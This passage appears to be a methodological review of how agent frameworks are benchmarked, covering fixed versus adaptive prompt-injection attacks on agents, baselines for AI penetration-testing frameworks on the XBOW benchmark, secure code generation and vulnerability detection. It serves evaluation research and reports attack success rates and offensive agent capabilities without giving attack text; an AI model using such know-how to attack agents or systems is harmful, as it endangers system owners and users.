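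Fixed attacks avoid this problem because anyone can run them again, on the same model or its successor. They also allow a matched comparison and a paired test, which separately tuned attacks do not. Adaptive attacks are also hard to reproduce. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that few earlier ones have implementations that others can rerun. In its comparison on 80 *AgentDojo* scenarios, its own attacker succeeded in 6 and an existing one in 2, a difference that could be due to chance.

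Ji and colleagues defend fixed templates by arguing that most real attackers have limited computing power and know little about the system they attack. This is reasonable for mass attacks, such as planting the same text on thousands of web pages. The argument is weaker when the target is an agent that guards something valuable, or a widely used product that attackers can buy and test themselves.

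A fixed set still has to contain attacks that work. In the Progent study, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 58% of the time in a Slack environment, 19% in banking and never in the office workspace. No defense can lower the workspace rate, and the average baseline falls from 26% to 10% if the developer leaves out Slack. Published attacks also become less effective over time, because developers can train models and build filters to resist them.

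A developer can combine the two approaches by tuning attacks separately on the undefended model and the framework, with the same budget for each, and then freezing both sets. If every frozen attack is run in both conditions, the two again face the same attacks, and the developer can see how well attacks tuned on one system work on the other. The developer can then count a task as lost if any attack succeeds on it, as long as both conditions get the same number of attempts. The final rates should come from tasks that were not used for tuning, as in CAISI's test.

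## Baselines for frameworks that do security tasks

A baseline set too low exaggerates the gain from a penetration-testing framework. Dhakal and colleagues studied how much such frameworks add to an ordinary coding agent, using the XBOW benchmark of 104 web applications, which covers 26 categories of weakness. Each application hides a flag, a secret string that an attacker can reach only by exploiting the weakness.

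### Two passes with three coding agents

Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag before each run, so an agent couldn't succeed by recalling an old one. A task counted as solved only if the new flag appeared in the run's transcript. All three agents used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and could spend at most $0.75 per task. Each agent ran through the benchmark twice.

| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Average score | Solved in both passes | Solved at least once |
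|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 67.3% | 59 | 81 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 53.4% | 44 | 67 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 50.0% | 39 | 65 |

The researchers chose Codex as the baseline because it did best on every measure. Adding security instructions lowered its score and raised its cost. Codex averaged 61 tasks with a detailed task prompt and 64 with a security-specific system prompt. A developer who added such a prompt to give the plain agent a fairer chance could therefore have weakened the baseline.

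### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues define the architecture residual as a specialised framework's published score minus the average score of a plain agent on the closest available model. They calculate it for two frameworks.

*Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (David and Gervais, 2025) introduced MAPTA, which solved 80 of the 104 tasks (76.9%) with GPT-5, 9.6 points above Codex's 67.3%. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PentestGPT V2, which estimates how difficult each line of attack will be and drops those that look intractable. It scored 85% with GPT-5.2. Codex solved 84 and 82 tasks with the same model, an average of 79.8%, which is 5.2 points lower.

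Codex missed fewer tasks with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5, so the smaller residual for PentestGPT V2 doesn't mean that it adds less than MAPTA. MAPTA's lead of 10 tasks is 29% of the 34 that Codex missed with GPT-5, and PentestGPT V2's lead is 26% of those that Codex missed with GPT-5.2.

A ten-task lead could also be due to chance. An unpaired test of 80 against 70 out of 104 gives a p-value of about 0.12, and a paired test would need MAPTA's result on each task.

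### MAPTA's gain over different baselines

| Baseline | Tasks solved | MAPTA's absolute gain (points) | MAPTA's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi, second pass | 46 (44.2%) | 32.7 | 74% |
| OpenCode, first pass | 57 (54.8%) | 22.1 | 40% |
| Codex with detailed security prompt, average | 61 (58.7%) | 18.3 | 31% |
| Codex, average | 70 (67.3%) | 9.6 | 14% |
| Codex, either of two passes | 81 (77.9%) | −1.0 | −1% |
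| Codex with GPT-5.5, average | 96 (92.3%) | −15.4 | −17% |

The first five baselines all use GPT-5, but the gain still depends on which one MAPTA is compared with. Dhakal and colleagues suggest that a residual above 15 points means a substantial advantage, one between 5 and 15 points means the architecture may help, and one of 5 points or less has little practical importance. By that scale, MAPTA has a substantial advantage over OpenCode, a possible one over Codex and none over two passes of Codex. Pi's scores on its two passes differ by 11.5 points, so variation between passes can exceed the 5-point threshold.

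Specialised frameworks can be weak baselines. Deng and colleagues ran five earlier penetration-testing systems on the same benchmark with GPT-5 and reported the best of three trials. The systems still scored between 40% and 49%, below Pi's 50.0% average, although differences in test software and settings may explain some of the gap.

Deng and colleagues report that PentestGPT V2 achieved a relative improvement of 39% to 49% over its baselines, depending on the model. The relative gain over plain Codex on GPT-5.2 is only 6.5%. The larger figures might still be useful to someone choosing between specialised systems, but they don't show how much a specialised system improves on an ordinary coding agent.

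### Repeated attempts and equal budgets

Codex solved 70 tasks in each of two passes. It solved 59 tasks both times and another 22 only once, 11 in each pass. Counting every task solved at least once gives 81, one more than MAPTA.

A script that ran Codex twice and returned any flag it found would have a residual of 10.6 points when measured against Codex's average for a single pass, more than MAPTA's 9.6. With GPT-5.2, two passes together solved 92 tasks, so the script's residual would be 8.7 points, compared with 5.2 for PentestGPT V2. If a framework restarts failed attempts or has several agents work on the same task, its baseline therefore needs a similar budget. Otherwise, the extra attempts could account for the whole gain.

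MAPTA's run cost $21.38, while one pass of Codex cost $27.71 and two cost $55.42, so higher spending doesn't explain MAPTA's score. If the budget is measured in dollars, comparing MAPTA with two passes of Codex gives Codex too much. To match MAPTA's cost, Codex would have to stop before finishing its first pass.

Giving every agent the same spending cap doesn't make them spend the same amount. OpenCode often stopped early without solving the task, and spent an average of $0.115 per task against $0.266 for Codex. Codex solved 13 more tasks than OpenCode in their first passes. The gap shrank to three when OpenCode got a second pass, which brought its total to 67 tasks solved and $23.86 spent, slightly less than Codex's single pass cost.

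Studies outside security find that using several agents often has no advantage when budgets are equal. *PACE* (2026) summarises several audits in which multi-agent systems tied with or trailed simpler methods. One audit found that the benefit of multiple agents shrank as the underlying model improved and turned negative once the model alone scored above about 45%.

Token budgets are also hard to match. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash the same requested budget of thinking tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 55.1% of questions correctly and a sequence of agents answered 50.7%. With 100 tokens, the sequence led by 46.2% to 33.3%, but it did more work on the same requested budget, writing an estimated 753 tokens of visible text compared with the single agent's 197.

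### Progress in the underlying model

With GPT-5.5, plain Codex solved 96 tasks in each of two passes and 99 in at least one. Its average of 92.3% is higher than the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reached in its best run with Claude Opus 4.5. The models differ, so this comparison doesn't show which framework is better.

Dhakal and colleagues raised the spending cap from $0.75 to $5.00 for GPT-5.5, which complicates the comparison between models. The higher cap explains only part of the improvement, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each. The newer model may also have learned about the public benchmark during training. The flags are random, so it can't repeat an old answer, but it could still recognise a challenge.

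An average pass with GPT-5.5 left only eight tasks unsolved, so even a framework that solved every task on this benchmark would have a residual of 7.7 points, less than MAPTA had with GPT-5. Measuring what frameworks add to newer models will require harder tasks.

Deng and colleagues found that differences between specialised systems also shrink as models improve. On XBOW, the five earlier systems scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the gap between best and worst fell from 12 points to 9. Deng and colleagues say that gaps shrank by over half, but they divide each gap by the lowest score, which also rose. Even by that measure, the gap on XBOW fell by just under half, from 44% to 22.5%.

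One argument is that many agent frameworks compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have. Summarising earlier steps, for example, is less useful when a model can read a much longer input. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) reports a related result for attacks that combine several vulnerabilities. Three simple single-agent frameworks did poorly on these attacks with a DeepSeek model but completed them reliably with Claude Opus 4.6. The study still found that explicit memory helps, because it carries evidence from one step to the next.

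### Unmatched settings in the residual

Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, so each residual compares results from different laboratories. About 40 of the 104 targets needed repairs before they would run. David and Gervais had repaired 43 for their own tests, and the two sets of repairs may have made some tasks easier or harder.

The settings for GPT-5 also differed. David and Gervais describe theirs as "high-effort", while Codex ran at medium effort. More reasoning by the model, rather than the framework, could account for some of the 9.6 points.

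It is also unclear what MAPTA's score measures. The full system has a coordinator that plans the attack, sandbox agents that carry it out and a validation agent that checks the result, but David and Gervais say they used only the coordinator on XBOW. It ran shell commands and Python code directly, and finding the flag replaced the validation step. This set-up is close to a plain agent with its own prompts and stopping rules, so the 9.6 points can't be credited to cooperation between agents. Dhakal and colleagues nevertheless list multi-agent roles among the parts that MAPTA has and Codex lacks.

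The comparison with PentestGPT V2 may overstate the residual because it subtracts Codex's average from what may be a best result. With Claude Opus 4.5, PentestGPT V2 averaged 89% and reached 91% in its best run. If its 85% with GPT-5.2 is also a best result, subtracting Codex's better pass with the same model, which scored 80.8%, would reduce the difference to 4.2 points.

### The case for specialised frameworks

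MAPTA solved more tasks than Codex and cost 23% less, at $0.206 per task. It used about 55 million tokens for the whole benchmark, compared with about 92 million in an average Codex pass. Even if its higher success rate were due to chance, the lower cost would be useful to someone scanning many applications.

*AWE* (2026) makes a stronger claim about cost. Its framework, which has specialised agents for particular weaknesses, solved 54 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, far fewer than MAPTA, but cost $7.73 in total.

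| System | Model | Tasks solved per pass | Cost per pass | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5 | 70 | $27.71 | $0.40 |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 80 | $21.38 | $0.27 |
| Pi | GPT-5 | 52 | $12.00 | $0.23 |
| OpenCode | GPT-5 | 55.5 | $11.93 | $0.21 |
| AWE | Claude Sonnet 4 | 54 | $7.73 | $0.14 |

The cost advantage also depends on the baseline. MAPTA was cheaper per solved task than Codex but more expensive than OpenCode or Pi, although it solved many more tasks, probably including harder ones. AWE solved about as many tasks as OpenCode for roughly two-thirds of the cost, but the two used different models.

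PentestGPT V2's cost is harder to compare because its published figure is a median of $0.18 per task, while the figure for Codex with GPT-5.2 is a mean of $0.486. Expensive failures raise a mean much more than a median. For MAPTA, the median was $0.117 and the mean was $0.206.

Specialised frameworks may save money mainly by giving up on failing attempts sooner. With GPT-5, Codex spent an average of $0.150 on tasks it solved and $0.505 on tasks it didn't. David and Gervais found a similar pattern with MAPTA and suggest stopping after about 40 tool calls or $0.30. A developer could add the same rule to a plain agent, which would make it a stronger baseline for comparing costs.

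The best argument for specialised frameworks is their performance on longer attacks. Most XBOW tasks take one to three steps, while an attack on GOAD, a simulated company network, may take five to ten. In a sample of failed runs by the five earlier systems, Deng and colleagues found that better tools would fix 68% of failures on XBOW. On GOAD, 79% of failures persisted despite better tools, because agents lost track of information or pursued the wrong path. PentestGPT V2 compromised four of GOAD's five hosts, while earlier systems compromised at most two. Dhakal and colleagues didn't test their plain agents on GOAD, so PentestGPT V2's gain over a coding agent there is unknown.

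### Writing secure code

Researchers have also compared frameworks with direct prompting for writing secure code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) present SecGent in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*. SecGent looks up descriptions of weaknesses relevant to a programming task, writes tests, and uses failed tests to guide up to two repairs. They evaluated it on 119 tasks, counting a program as successful only if it worked correctly and passed the benchmark's own security tests.

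With Claude Sonnet 5.5, direct prompting succeeded 81.2% of the time and SecGent 92.1%, a gain of 10.9 points. AutoGen, a general framework in which one agent writes code and another reviews it, reached 87.9%. SecGent's gain over this stronger baseline is 4.2 points.

The direct prompt didn't ask for secure code, so some of the 10.9 points may come from simply asking for it. SecGent scored 89.4% without its repair loop, so the security instructions and weakness descriptions account for 8.2 points and the repairs for 2.7. *SecureForge* (2026) tests the effect of asking more directly, for another secure-coding method. Its baselines include a plain request, a request for secure code and a prompt that names the weakness under test. The paper reports that none of them reduced weaknesses as much as the full method did.

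SecGent also uses more computation than direct prompting. One attempt can take five calls to write, test and repair the code, plus four to find relevant weaknesses. Al Mamun and Uddin didn't equalise the budgets, but they reported how often at least one of five attempts succeeded. The retrieval baseline in this table adds a security instruction and weakness descriptions to the prompt but doesn't test or repair the code.

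| Model | Direct, one attempt | Direct, any of five | Retrieval, any of five | SecGent, one attempt | SecGent, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9% | 63.9% | 79.8% | 77.1% | 85.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6% | 75.6% | 84.0% | 79.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6% | 65.5% | 75.6% | 63.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6% | 64.7% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2% | 87.4% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 94.1% |

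The "any of five" scores overstate what a programmer would get from the baselines, because the programmer wouldn't know which of the five programs was secure. They are upper limits for any method of choosing among those programs. With Sonnet 5.5, one SecGent attempt scores above both limits, so extra attempts alone don't explain its gain. With the four open models, one SecGent attempt scores below five attempts with retrieval, so its advantage at equal cost remains uncertain.

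SecGent also beat a plain coding agent. On 48 of the tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 succeeded 87.9% of the time when asked for secure code, and SecGent succeeded 93.3% of the time. The difference is equivalent to fewer than three tasks.

A general coding agent isn't always a stronger baseline than direct prompting. *DualGauge* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 307 programming tasks described only in ordinary language. In Python, Claude Opus 4.7 produced correct and secure code for 10.2% of tasks when prompted directly and 4.9% in Claude Code. With GPT-5.4, Codex reached 24.3% and OpenHands 9.5%. Direct GPT-5 scored 14.8%, but it is an older model, so the difference between it and Codex doesn't isolate the framework's effect.

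The researchers found that OpenHands spent over half its actions on work suited to an existing codebase, such as searching for project files, although it started in an empty folder. They therefore don't extend their results to ordinary software projects. On tasks that start in an empty folder, a developer who used OpenHands as the baseline would report a larger gain than one who used the model prompted directly.

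### Finding vulnerabilities

Frameworks can produce much larger gains in vulnerability detection when the baseline is a single prompt. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), DeepSeek V3 failed to identify the vulnerability in more than 80% of cases with simple prompting, but in 26% inside SWE-agent, a general coding framework. The agent could examine small sections of code over many steps and had no budget limit, while the simple prompt covered the whole codebase at once. The result is good evidence for giving a model tools and time, but it doesn't show that a specialised framework is necessary.

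*Revelio* (2026) presents a framework for finding memory errors and uses baselines that can help separate these effects. The simplest baseline already gives the model a command line and a tool for checking whether an input crashes the program. A second baseline adds a written description of the procedure, telling the model to form hypotheses and then confirm them. If the second baseline matched the full framework, the written procedure would be enough without software to enforce it.

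Evidence is mixed on whether several agents find more vulnerabilities than one. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) reports that single-agent systems were slightly better at finding flaws in smart contracts, although multi-agent systems took nearly twice as many steps. *MetaVul* (2026) reports that its single-agent framework outperformed several multi-agent detectors when all of them used GPT-4o. An automated search over possible designs produced that framework, so a well-chosen framework may still help even if extra agents don't.

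Combining several attempts is also riskier in detection than on XBOW, where the flag confirms a success. A detector that reports a flaw whenever any of its agents does will find more real flaws but raise more false alarms. *MultiVer* (2026) combines four agents this way and finds 17 percentage points more of the vulnerable samples than a single agent, but only 48.8% of its warnings are correct. Its test set contains 100 vulnerable samples and 102 fixed ones, so a program that reported every sample as vulnerable would be right 49.5% of the time and miss no vulnerable samples.
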